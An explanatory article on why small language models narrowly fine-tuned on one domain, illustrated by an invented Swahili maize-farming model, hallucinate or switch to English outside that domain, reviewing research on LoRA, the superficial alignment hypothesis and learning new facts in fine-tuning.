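# Hallucination and language switching in small instruction-tuned models outside their fine-tuning domain

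## Small models, instruction tuning and prompts outside the domain

A developer who wants a question-answering assistant for one subject can take a small, freely downloadable language model and train it further on a few thousand questions paired with good answers. The resulting model usually works well within that subject, but it can fail in two ways when users ask about other things. It may hallucinate, giving a fluent answer that presents something false as fact. It may also answer in the language that made up most of its original training text, usually English, when the user wrote in another. This language reversion is one form of what Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) call language confusion in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*; one of their examples is an Arabic prompt answered entirely in English. Researchers have mostly studied the two failures separately,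 but both arise from how such a model is made.

### From next-token prediction to a base model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often one token, while a rare word splits into several. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and LFM2, a family of small models from Liquid AI, has 65,536. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), Liquid AI designed the LFM2 vocabulary to encode seven languages efficiently: English, Japanese, Arabic, Korean, Spanish, French and German. A word in another language, such as Swahili, will probably split into more tokens.

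The model uses the tokens so far to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The answer's content and language are both determined one token at a time, and no step looks up a fact or fixes the language for the whole answer.

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers in its weight matrices, so that the model assigns a high probability to the actual next token throughout a very large body of text. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Liquid AI trained its LFM2 models of 350 million to 2.6 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens and then on another trillion of higher quality, with the predictions of an older 7-billion-parameter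 model as an additional training signal.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, the model may generate the answer or more questions, because quizzes and exam papers contain both patterns.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains the base model on example prompts with the answers that the developer wants. For a prompt x and a desired answer made of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

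L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum usually runs over only the answer's tokens, with the prompt serving as context. Training lowers the average of L over all examples.

The formula has no term for truth or language. If a desired answer states a fact that the base model lacks, the loss still falls when the tokens of that answer become more probable. If every desired answer is in Swahili, training makes Swahili tokens more probable after prompts like those in the training set. The loss does not measure how the model responds to other kinds of prompt.

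General-purpose instruction tuning prepares a model for varied prompts by training it on a broad mix of examples. For the LFM2 models up to 2.6 billion parameters, Liquid AI used about 5.39 million examples from 67 sources, with 80% in English and the rest spread evenly over seven other languages. It also filtered out examples that contained refusals. Public collections can be narrower in language. *Fixing It in Post* (2025), a comparison of two such collections, found that 99.3% of the examples in SmolTalk are in English. Narrow tuning uses a few hundred to tens of thousands of examples from one subject or task. A set of 2,000 examples is about 1/2,700 the size of the LFM2 mixture.

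### Full tuning and low-rank adapters

Full tuning lets every parameter change. For a small model on modest hardware, developers often choose low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. Take one weight matrix W with m rows and n columns. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices beside it, A with m rows and r columns and B with r rows and n columns, where the rank r is far smaller than m or n. The layer then computes with

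W′ = W + (α/r)AB

where α is a fixed scaling factor. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 and a rank of 16, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers against 4,194,304 in W, one sixty-fourth. The method rests on a hypothesis, which *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) sets out, that the changes a model needs in fine-tuning have a simple structure that low-rank matrices can hold.

Whether adapters match full tuning depends on the task and on the adapters' rank and placement. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) collects the earlier measurements. On GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, adapters matched or beat full tuning with 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters. On Llama 2 7B, a small model, adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full tuning on code and mathematics. Rank 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining, in which the model trains on more raw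 text. On the first LLaMA 7B, adapters on every linear layer matched full tuning, while adapters on only two of the attention matrices fell short.

Developers also cannot rely on a LoRA adapter to preserve the base model's knowledge. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) acknowledges that LoRA tends to forget less than full tuning but treats the remaining losses in general knowledge and commonsense reasoning as a serious problem. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) attribute much of LoRA's reputation for forgetting less to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They tuned GPT-2 small and Llama 2 7B at a range of rates and compared checkpoints from all the runs. For any LoRA checkpoint, they could find a fully tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, provided that full tuning used the same optimizer (the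 rule that turns errors into parameter changes) as pretraining. When they kept only the rate that was best for learning, LoRA again forgot less. For GPT-2, they measured forgetting by the prediction penalty on general web text, which is coarser than counting the correct answers that disappear.

### What counts as small

A small model has up to about 10 billion parameters. *Honest AI* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar limit of "fewer than 10 billion". Usage varies, and the French developer Mistral applies the word to a 14-billion-parameter model released alongside one with 675 billion. The gap between small and large models has since grown. Mistral Large 4, whose weights the company released in October 2026, has 1 trillion parameters, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is more than 600 times as many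 as a 1.5-billion-parameter model has.

Small models can still be trained on a lot of data. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter text model from the same month that was pretrained on 22 trillion tokens. Stored at four bits per parameter, it takes up about one gigabyte, and it can be tuned on a single graphics processor. Such models therefore appeal to people with little money or no network. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the handset, without any signal. That system is not a chatbot, but a farming assistant in Swahili would face the same constraints.

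### How one language comes to dominate

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English speakers make up 18.5% of the world's speakers, while English pages make up 42.1% of Common Crawl, a public web archive from which developers draw much of their pretraining text. Developers' choices then raise the English share further. LFM2 models with up to 2.6 billion parameters were trained on a mixture of roughly 75% English, 20% other languages and 5% code. Meta reported an English share of 89.7% for Llama 2.

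Most developers don't publish a breakdown of their training data by language. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) estimated it by having each base model generate 100,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens from only a start-of-text marker, then running a language identifier over the results. English made up 92.3% of the output for Llama 3.1 8B, 77.7% for Qwen2.5-3B, 74.9% for Gemma 3 4B and 73.4% for Qwen3-4B, which also produced 22.8% Chinese. To check the method, they compared its results for Llama 2 7B with Meta's published shares and found a rank correlation of 0.77. Because a rank correlation tests the order of the languages, this check supports the order more than the exact percentages.

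A small share of the training data can still be a lot of text. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) points out that German's 0.17% of Llama 2's two trillion tokens is 3.4 billion tokens. Other languages had much less. Meta's table lists only the 27 languages above 0.005%, and *MEXA* (2024) notes that Arabic, Hindi and Thai are not among them. By that count, each had at most about 100 million tokens.

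The pretraining loss adds up over tokens, so the language with the most tokens contributes most of the corrections to the model's weights. This affects both the model's ability in each language and which language it writes in. On the same school mathematics problems in translation, Takase and Honda measured 78.8% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B in English and 54.8% in Swahili. Worked examples with English answers raised the Swahili score only to 56.0%, about three more problems in 250, which suggests that writing the answer in Swahili was not the main obstacle. Without a prompt, these base models mostly produce English. A Swahili prompt makes Swahili output more likely, because Swahili text tends to continue in Swahili, but a mostly English model has seen far fewer examples of this than of English following English.

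### A maize model in Swahili

The model, data and answers in this example are invented. A team takes a base model of 1.5 billion parameters whose pretraining text was mostly English, with a little Swahili, and tunes it on 2,000 Swahili question-answer pairs about maize farming. The answers are one or two sentences long and confident in tone, and none of them is *sijui* ("I don't know").

The maize model works well on questions inside its domain. When asked in Swahili *Ni wakati gani mzuri wa kupanda mahindi?* ("When is a good time to plant maize?"), it gives sound advice in the same language: *Panda mahindi mwanzoni mwa msimu wa mvua, udongo ukiwa na unyevu wa kutosha* ("Plant maize at the start of the rainy season, when the soil is moist enough").

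A farmer who lives near Lake Tanganyika then asks how deep the lake is (*Ziwa Tanganyika lina kina cha mita ngapi?*). The answer, *Ziwa Tanganyika lina kina cha mita 640*, is as brisk as the maize advice but wrong by a wide margin, since the lake's maximum depth is about 1,470 metres. Another user asks how vaccines work (*Chanjo hufanya kazi vipi?*) and gets an answer in English, "Vaccines train the immune system to recognise a germ before a real infection." The answer is correct, but someone who reads only Swahili can't use it.

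### Three ways to be outside the domain

The lake and vaccine prompts are both far from maize, but "outside the domain" covers at least three situations that need different remedies.

With a *new subject*, the tuning examples don't cover the topic but the base model "knows" it, meaning that it can produce the right answer under a fair test. We can safely assume that the base model knows the capital of France, so if the maize model gets it wrong, tuning has damaged that knowledge or made it harder to reach.

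In cases of *missing knowledge*, the base model doesn't have the answer either. For example, hardly any text records who was the first headteacher of the primary school in Kibaigwa, a market town in central Tanzania, and a model of this size has almost certainly not retained the name. The only good response is to abstain, but the maize model was never trained on examples of abstention.

A prompt can have a *new form or language* even when its content is familiar. A Swahili request for a letter to a bank about a loan for maize seed keeps the language and topic, but it is not a short question with a short answer. Asking "When should I plant maize?" in English changes only the language.

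| Prompt | Tuning examples | Base model | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to plant maize (Swahili) | Cover it | Knows it | Inside the domain |
| Capital of France (Swahili) | Lack the subject | Knows it | New subject |
| First headteacher in Kibaigwa (Swahili) | Lack the subject | Does not know it | Missing knowledge |
| Yesterday's maize price in Kibaigwa (Swahili) | Cover the subject | Does not know it | Missing knowledge, inside the domain |
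| When to plant maize (English) | Lack the language | Knows it | New language |
| Depth of Lake Tanganyika (Swahili) | Lack the subject | Knows it in English only | New subject and missing knowledge |

The lake question is hard to classify. Suppose the base model gives 1,470 metres when asked in English and a wrong figure when asked in Swahili. The prompt then counts as a new subject if tested in English and as missing knowledge if tested in Swahili. Both labels are right, because what a model can produce depends partly on the language of the question. The Llama 3.1 mathematics scores suggest this for skills, though not necessarily for facts.

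A model's knowledge and its tuning domain have different limits. Pretraining on trillions of tokens determined what the model knows, while the team defined the tuning domain by choosing 2,000 questions. A question about yesterday's maize price matches the tuning examples in subject, form and language, but the model cannot know the answer. It can easily answer a question about France, even though the subject is far outside the examples. A rule that tells the assistant to decline anything not about maize would therefore block some good answers and allow some of the worst fabricated ones.

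Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They write that models tend to produce plausible falsehoods outside the pretraining distribution and nonsense outside the fine-tuning distribution. The distinction is useful as a first guess about which failure to expect in each case, but the vaccine answer fits neither category because its content is sound and only its language is wrong.

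### Estimating the distance

To find out whether a base model can already answer a question, researchers test it before tuning. Because a base model only continues text, they put a few solved questions before the new one to show what kind of continuation should follow. This is called few-shot prompting. Kang and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They sampled 12 answers to each question and used the number of wrong ones as its unfamiliarity score. For multiple-choice questions, they used the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct option. A question counts as unfamiliar when its score passes a threshold the researchers choose, so the boundary depends partly on their choice.

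For the maize team, the question about the capital of France might score 0 out of 12 and the one about the Kibaigwa headteacher 12. The lake question needs a separate test in each language, and might score 2 in English and 10 in Swahili. The same procedure can sort the 2,000 tuning pairs, some of which will contain facts that the base model lacks, such as the yield of a local seed variety. Those pairs have a disproportionate effect, since Kang and colleagues found that their answers shape what the tuned model produces for unfamiliar prompts in general. The test's main limit is that someone must already have the correct answer, so it can map a model's knowledge in advance but cannot check its answers to live questions.

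Distance from the tuning set is easier to measure. The crudest method counts shared runs of words. A better one uses an encoder, a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers (an embedding) such that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings q and w is

cos(q, w) = (q · w) / (‖q‖ ‖w‖)

and it approaches 1 as their directions coincide. The team can compare a new prompt with all 2,000 tuning questions and keep the highest value; a low maximum means that nothing in the set resembles the prompt. Liquid AI used both approaches for a related purpose when it removed benchmark questions from its tuning data, with exact matching of word sequences for copies and semantic similarity for paraphrases.

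Similarity measures topic, and a close match in topic guarantees little. Chen and colleagues used cosine similarity to pick web sentences that might help a model answer a question, and suspected that even passages scoring above 0.7 were often too general or vague to be useful. Similarly, a question about yesterday's price in Kibaigwa would score close to the tuning questions. An encoder trained on many languages is also built to place "When should I plant maize?" next to its Swahili translation, so its similarity scores hide a change in the prompt's language, which may change the language of the answer. A language identifier of the kind that Takase and Honda used would detect that change.

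## Style, format and knowledge

The maize model's answer about Lake Tanganyika matched its tuning examples in length and confident tone, but it contained a wrong figure. Tuning had clearly taught the model a way of answering. Researchers disagree about whether tuning can also teach abilities and facts, partly because they use words such as "knowledge" and "capability" loosely.

### Five things an answer can contain

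*Style* is the choice of wording, tone and length. An editor could change the style of an answer without changing any of its claims. *Format* is how the answer is arranged, including whether it is one sentence or a numbered list, whether the working comes before or after the result, and where the answer stops. A *skill* is a procedure that gives correct results on new inputs, such as adding two prices or translating a sentence. A *single fact* is a statement, such as the depth of a particular lake, that the model can only have learned from its training text because nothing else it has learned implies it. *World knowledge* is the large, connected body of such facts that lets a model answer questions nobody listed in advance.

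Many learned habits mix style, format and knowledge, so a format can require facts that the model lacks. Suppose that every maize answer in the fine-tuning data ends with a source, such as "Ministry of Agriculture, 2019". Ending with a source is a matter of format, but the name and year are facts. When asked about vaccines, the tuned model may produce text formatted as a reference whether or not it has learned a real one.

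A medical disclaimer is harder to classify as style or knowledge. If the model attaches "see a doctor" to every health answer, the disclaimer is purely style. If it adds the disclaimer only for dangerous symptoms, it is using knowledge of which symptoms those are. Both models would add it for a serious complaint, so a tester has to include mild complaints to tell them apart.

Unit conversion involves three of the five. To turn 2.5 acres into hectares, a model needs the fact that an acre is about 0.405 hectares and the skill of multiplying. Giving the result in both units is a matter of format. An answer of 1.21 hectares is well formed but wrong, and a reader can't tell from it whether the model got the conversion factor or the multiplication wrong. Asking for the conversion factor alone, then supplying it and asking for the product, would test each separately.

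### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In this literature, "alignment" means training a base model to answer as its users want, often by instruction tuning. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that this training is superficial because a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining. Since pretraining text contains answers in many styles, from terse to rambling, tuning only has to teach the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They argued that a rather small set of examples should therefore be enough. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes this as a dominant view.

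The conclusion also assumes that selecting a way of answering takes little data. The conclusion can be true even if the premise about knowledge is false, because a thousand examples might produce answers that people like only for their style. The premise covers capabilities as well as knowledge, so evidence that tuning builds skills would count against it even if tuning added no facts.

To test the idea, Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, much larger than the small models covered here, on 1,000 examples. They took most of the examples from question-and-answer forums and how-to articles and wrote most of the rest themselves, aiming for varied prompts and a uniform style of answer. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of the leading systems of April 2023. The workers rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of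 comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples.

These were judgements of preference, which do not separate factual accuracy from other qualities. There is little evidence on unusual prompts. The researchers graded answers to 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set and counted 4 failures, compared with 6 in a general sample of 50.

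LIMA's experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA are closer to the maize team's situation. Training on up to 16 times as many forum examples did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the model's helpfulness. Training on 2,000 varied forum questions produced better answers than training on 2,000 uniform "how to" questions, although the two sources may differ in other ways. The maize set is as large as either of these sets but much more uniform, so LIMA's success with few examples does not necessarily apply to it.

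In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 7B on one narrow task at a time and gave it general prompts. A language model then judged its answers against those of a normally instruction-tuned Llama 2 7B. A 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4% of comparisons. Tuning on poems raised this to 22.9% and tuning on school mathematics to 23.7%, while tuning on chess games gave no improvement. When asked for something far from poetry, such as a recipe, the poetry model generally followed the instruction instead of writing verse.

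Two further results from Hewitt and colleagues support the idea that tuning selects among existing behaviours. Training on the LIMA answers without the questions gave a win rate of 43.3%, even though this cannot teach a model which answer belongs to which question. The base model could already often match answers to questions. It gave the right answer a higher probability than a random other answer 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. Llama 2's pretraining text may have included instruction data, but results were similar for OLMo-7B, whose developers did not deliberately include any.

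The selection can be very simple. Hewitt and colleagues reached a 24.4% win rate without tuning, by adjusting the base model's probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules made the answer more likely to end as it grew longer, penalised repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that, in a related experiment on the much larger Llama 3 70B, a few stylistic tokens, such as "Sure", were enough to narrow a base model's likely continuations to the range typical of an aligned model.

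### The arithmetic of scale

At 100 tokens each, the maize team's 2,000 fine-tuning examples total 200,000 tokens. A base model of similar size, such as one of the LFM2 models, was pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, 50 million times as many.

This limits how much content tuning can add. Even if every answer stated five facts, the set would contain 10,000 facts, nearly all about maize. When the tuned model explains vaccines correctly, the explanation must come from pretraining.

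Despite this ratio, tuning can change the model's behaviour on every prompt, because the tuning examples come last and all push it towards the same kind of answer. Zhou and colleagues raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45.2% to 76.1% by adding 30 conversations to LIMA's 1,000 single exchanges. The ratio also doesn't rule out the model learning facts from tuning, since more than a billion parameters can easily store a few thousand facts. Even a huge pretraining set may not contain a particular fact, such as the name of Kibaigwa's first headteacher.

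### Style without accuracy

If tuning mainly changes how a model answers, the model's style should improve much faster than its factual accuracy. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024, first released in 2023) measured both in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*. They tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on ChatGPT's answers, using up to 150 million tokens. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

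The researchers then compared the tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on specific features of style. To set a practical ceiling for similarity, they also compared two samples of ChatGPT's own answers with each other.

| Feature | LLaMA before tuning | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
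| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

However, accuracy on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, fell from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20% to 15% for the 13-billion-parameter model, while ChatGPT scored 31%. More imitation data also brought little or no gain in coding, mathematics or general knowledge. The models had almost fully acquired the confident tone after 20 million tokens, without a matching gain in knowledge.

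Training on a narrower set of about 6,000 synthetic examples modelled on Natural Questions instead raised the 7-billion model's score to 22% and the 13-billion model's to 27%. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' view that fine-tuning is a light way of training a model to extract what it already knows. But the benchmark counts only exact matches, so a chatty sentence containing the right name can fail where the name alone would pass. Some of the fall after general imitation, and some of the rise after targeted training, could therefore reflect answer length rather than knowledge.

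People can approve of answers that are factually wrong. A maize team that asks farmers whether they like the answers will learn about tone, but may miss an error such as a wrong figure for the lake's depth.

### Token choices under low-rank and full tuning

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, compared instruction-tuned models with their base models one token at a time. The models included Llama 2 7B and the 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1.5. They had a tuned model write an answer, then gave the base model the same prompt and preceding tokens at each position and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice. A token was "unshifted" if the base model ranked it first, "marginal" if second or third, and "shifted" if lower. They also measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when the predicted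 probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

LoRA-tuned models mostly chose the same tokens as the base model would have. The differences clustered in the first 5% of each sentence, in openers such as "However" and style words such as "typically". With full tuning, the differences were larger, ran through the whole sentence and affected all kinds of words. GPT-4 rated a LoRA model trained on 1,000 examples as more factual than a fully tuned one trained on 326,000. Enlarging the LoRA training set by the same factor made no significant difference. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that LoRA mostly learns how to begin a response, while full tuning degrades knowledge, partly by borrowing phrases from the tuning examples. By "knowledge" they mean both facts and skills.

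An unshifted token can still be false, because the method compares the tuned model with the base model and not with the facts. Suppose the maize model completes *Ziwa Tanganyika lina kina cha mita* ("Lake Tanganyika has a depth of … metres") with 640, which is wrong. If the base model, given the same words, also ranks 640 first, the figure counts as unshifted. The brisk sentence that needs a number would then have come from tuning, and the wrong number from pretraining.

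The comparison between LoRA and full tuning also has a problem, because Ghosh and colleagues trained both at the same learning rate, 0.00005. In experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA's best rate is about 10 times that of full tuning. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a median ratio of about 33. The shared rate was therefore probably too low for LoRA, too high for full tuning, or both. Liu and colleagues attributed much of LoRA's reputation for forgetting less to the learning rate.

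When the learning rate is chosen separately for each method, full tuning and LoRA look much more alike. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that full tuning matched or beat LoRA on held-out loss in all 72 comparisons, but that LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full tuning's improvement. This makes it unlikely that low-rank adapters can learn only style, though it doesn't overturn GPT-4's ratings, because loss doesn't measure factual accuracy. It still holds that a gentle update mainly changes how sentences begin, while a stronger one also changes their content.

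### Skills that keep improving

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that the supporting evidence came mostly from chatbot-style comparisons, in which cosmetic changes count for a lot. They tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps of reasoning. Performance P grew with the number of examples D as a power law:

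P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted for each model and task. If b were 5, each doubling of the data would multiply performance by about 1.15. The gains get harder to buy, but within the range tested they did not stop after a few hundred examples.

The researchers sorted the mistakes of Llama 3 8B and 70B into types to see what was improving. Formatting errors nearly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the data grew.

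They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on two sets of 1,000 examples, the LIMA collection and a set of school mathematics problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics model 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the style of the answers using LIMA's own comparison prompt, it preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24%.

Raghavendra and colleagues also challenged the premise about knowledge. They trained Llama 3 8B on 100 news events that happened after its pretraining data ended, and its accuracy on direct questions about them rose from 8% to 65%. The training had used these same questions, so the result mainly shows that tuning can store individual facts. On questions that required combining an event with another fact, accuracy rose only from 12% to 37%. A model first tuned on multi-step reasoning rose from 27% to 55%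 on the same questions.

Small sets can teach some facts, which is a real but narrow exception to "almost entirely". The reasoning results are more ambiguous. The researchers acknowledge that a model may either improve its reasoning or learn to apply reasoning it already had, and a higher score is consistent with both.

### Isolating the superficial part

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers h, and a final matrix W turns h into a score for each token in the vocabulary. They froze everything except this last step and added a trainable correction:

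scores = (W + ΔW)h

They then trained ΔW to make the base model's predictions match those of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's aligned version. Because h comes from the unchanged layers, ΔW can change which tokens the model is likely to produce but not how it processes the context. The researchers described anything ΔW could reproduce as superficial.

For Llama 2 7B, the correction removed toxic and unsafe answers on the tests as completely as full alignment did. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the base model scored 34%, the corrected model 66% and the chat model 68%. On school mathematics the scores were 3.7%, 14.0% and 23.0%, so the correction recovered only about half of the chat model's gain over the base model.

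On one bakery problem, the base model just added three unit prices. With the correction, the model set out the right steps in order and reached the sum 204 + 160 + 330, but wrote 894. The chat model wrote the correct answer, 694. Re-weighting the vocabulary supplied the format of a worked solution, but the correct digit depended on changes deeper in the network.

Chen, Perin and colleagues concluded that alignment is largely but not entirely superficial. Their percentages do not apply directly to the maize model, because the chat model had much more training than a narrow tuning set provides.

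### Task complexity

The two objections rest on different meanings of "superficial": needing few examples, and needing only a new output layer. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a common measure. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

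The program's length is measured in bits and includes everything it needs except the model itself, such as a prompt, training examples or adapter weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks need only a short program given a pretrained model, but would need a very long one without it.

No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers built many working programs and recorded the length and score of each. Some contained a compressed prompt, some contained compressed training examples and the code to tune on them, and others contained a finished adapter. The length of each program is an upper limit on the length needed to reach its score, since a shorter program might exist.

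For example, if the base model gives each correct token in the maize set a probability of one in eight on average, each token compresses to 3 bits and the whole set to 600,000 bits, or 75 kilobytes. A rank-16 adapter for a single 2,048-by-2,048 matrix, stored at 16 bits per number, takes about 131 kilobytes, so sending the data takes fewer bits than sending even this small part of the result.

The measured programs were often shorter still. On school mathematics, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of Olmo3 32B, a larger model, to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3 7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Following instructions with checkable rules, such as "use only lowercase", required longer programs, and each model reached its best score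 at a little over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. By comparison, Olmo3 7B's pretraining data was nearly 24 terabytes.

A separate comparison of training stages found that high scores depended on pretraining. The best program for a randomly initialised Olmo3 7B solved 1.1% of the mathematics problems, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version. After post-training, which includes instruction tuning, models could reach high scores with short programs, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits added little. Both developers had included training data for the mathematics and instruction tests in their post-training, which could explain part of this effect.

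The smallest model, the pretrained SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters, fits the hypothesis least well. It reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of all its weights at 16 bits each, so the best method found amounted to replacing the whole model.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues directly answer the power-law objection. Their version of the hypothesis is about how much information it takes to reach a given score, and it does not imply that a few examples are enough to reach the highest possible score. A program of 151 kilobytes brought Olmo3 32B to 78.4% on mathematics, and higher scores may need much more information. But the researchers set no threshold for a "short" program or a "high" score, which makes their version harder to refute than the original.

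They also reject defining superficial changes as those confined to the output layer. When they trained only that layer of Olmo3 7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate. A rough calculation for another model, Llama 2 7B, shows why they were long. Its output matrix has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, which take up about 262 megabytes at 16 bits each. A change confined to the output layer can therefore contain a lot of information, which weakens the case for using that layer to define superficiality. It doesn't contradict Chen, Perin and colleagues' finding that arithmetic depends on the deeper layers.

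The measure does not cover how a narrowly tuned model behaves outside its task, because the score is an average over that task's inputs. A short program that works well on maize questions may do anything when the question is about a lake. The main tasks also don't test the recall of facts. The definition suggests that a short prompt may be enough to retrieve 10,000 headteachers' names if the model has already learned them. If it has learned none of them, the program has to contain the names, which takes 300,000 bits at 30 bits per name and grows in proportion to the list.

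## Facts learned in fine-tuning

The maize team's 2,000 question-answer pairs contain some facts that the base model lacks. Suppose one pair says that Tumaini 3, an invented local maize variety, matures in 95 days. After tuning, the model answers the training question correctly, but whether it has learned the answer as a fact depends on how else it can use that fact.

### Four tests of one fact

| Test | Question, asked in Swahili | Correct answer |
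|---|---|---|
| Trained wording | How many days does Tumaini 3 take to mature? | 95 |
| Paraphrase | I sowed Tumaini 3 today. How long until it is ripe? | 95 days |
| Reverse | Which maize variety matures in 95 days? | Tumaini 3 |
| Step in reasoning | If I sow Tumaini 3 on 1 March, when will it be ripe? | 4 June |

A model can pass the first test by storing one sentence. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) treats only the second as a test of knowledge. It describes knowledge as information that the model can use whatever form it came in, whereas memorisation depends on the particular training text.

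The reverse test works only if no other variety in the set ripens in 95 days. To give the harvest date, the model must both recall the ripening time and count the days correctly. As with unit conversion, the tester can supply the fact in the prompt to find out whether the recall or the counting went wrong.

### SLiCK

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) developed SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), a few-shot test of what a base model knows. For each question they built ten prompts, each with four solved questions of the same kind. From each prompt they took one greedy answer, made by always choosing the most probable token, and 16 sampled answers, made by choosing tokens at random with likelier ones chosen more often. They used the 170 answers to place the fact in one of four categories.

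| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any result |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct |

For example, the base model always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind, which makes that fact HighlyKnown. Its greedy answers never gave Scott McGrew's occupation as journalist, but some sampled answers did, so that fact is WeaklyKnown.

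The Unknown label was reliable. After tuning on other facts, the models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. Numbers are probably harder to classify than names. Many maize varieties ripen in three to five months, so a base model with no training data on Tumaini 3 could output the correct answer, "95", once in 160 samples by chance, and the fact would count as WeaklyKnown.

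### What happens when the training set contains unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues tuned PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a Google model. Google has not published its parameter count, so it may not be small in the sense used here. Every training set had 6,142 short questions about facts from Wikidata, such as where a town is or whom someone married, but the share of Unknown facts varied. The researchers used full tuning for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and by the end the model answered every training question correctly.

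The test questions were about people and places not in the training set, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. The researchers use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer to a question that the base model could answer. This definition is narrower than the usual one and includes forgetting. They inferred the rate of such answers from test accuracy rather than counting them individually.

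The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than Known ones, meaning those in the other three categories. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the Known examples and few of the Unknown ones. As it went on to learn the Unknown facts, it gave more wrong answers elsewhere. A straight line described the relationship well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

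Accuracy here is in percent, and the equation accounts for 86% of the variation. If half the set is Unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. For such a set, measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at its early peak to 38.8% at the end of training.

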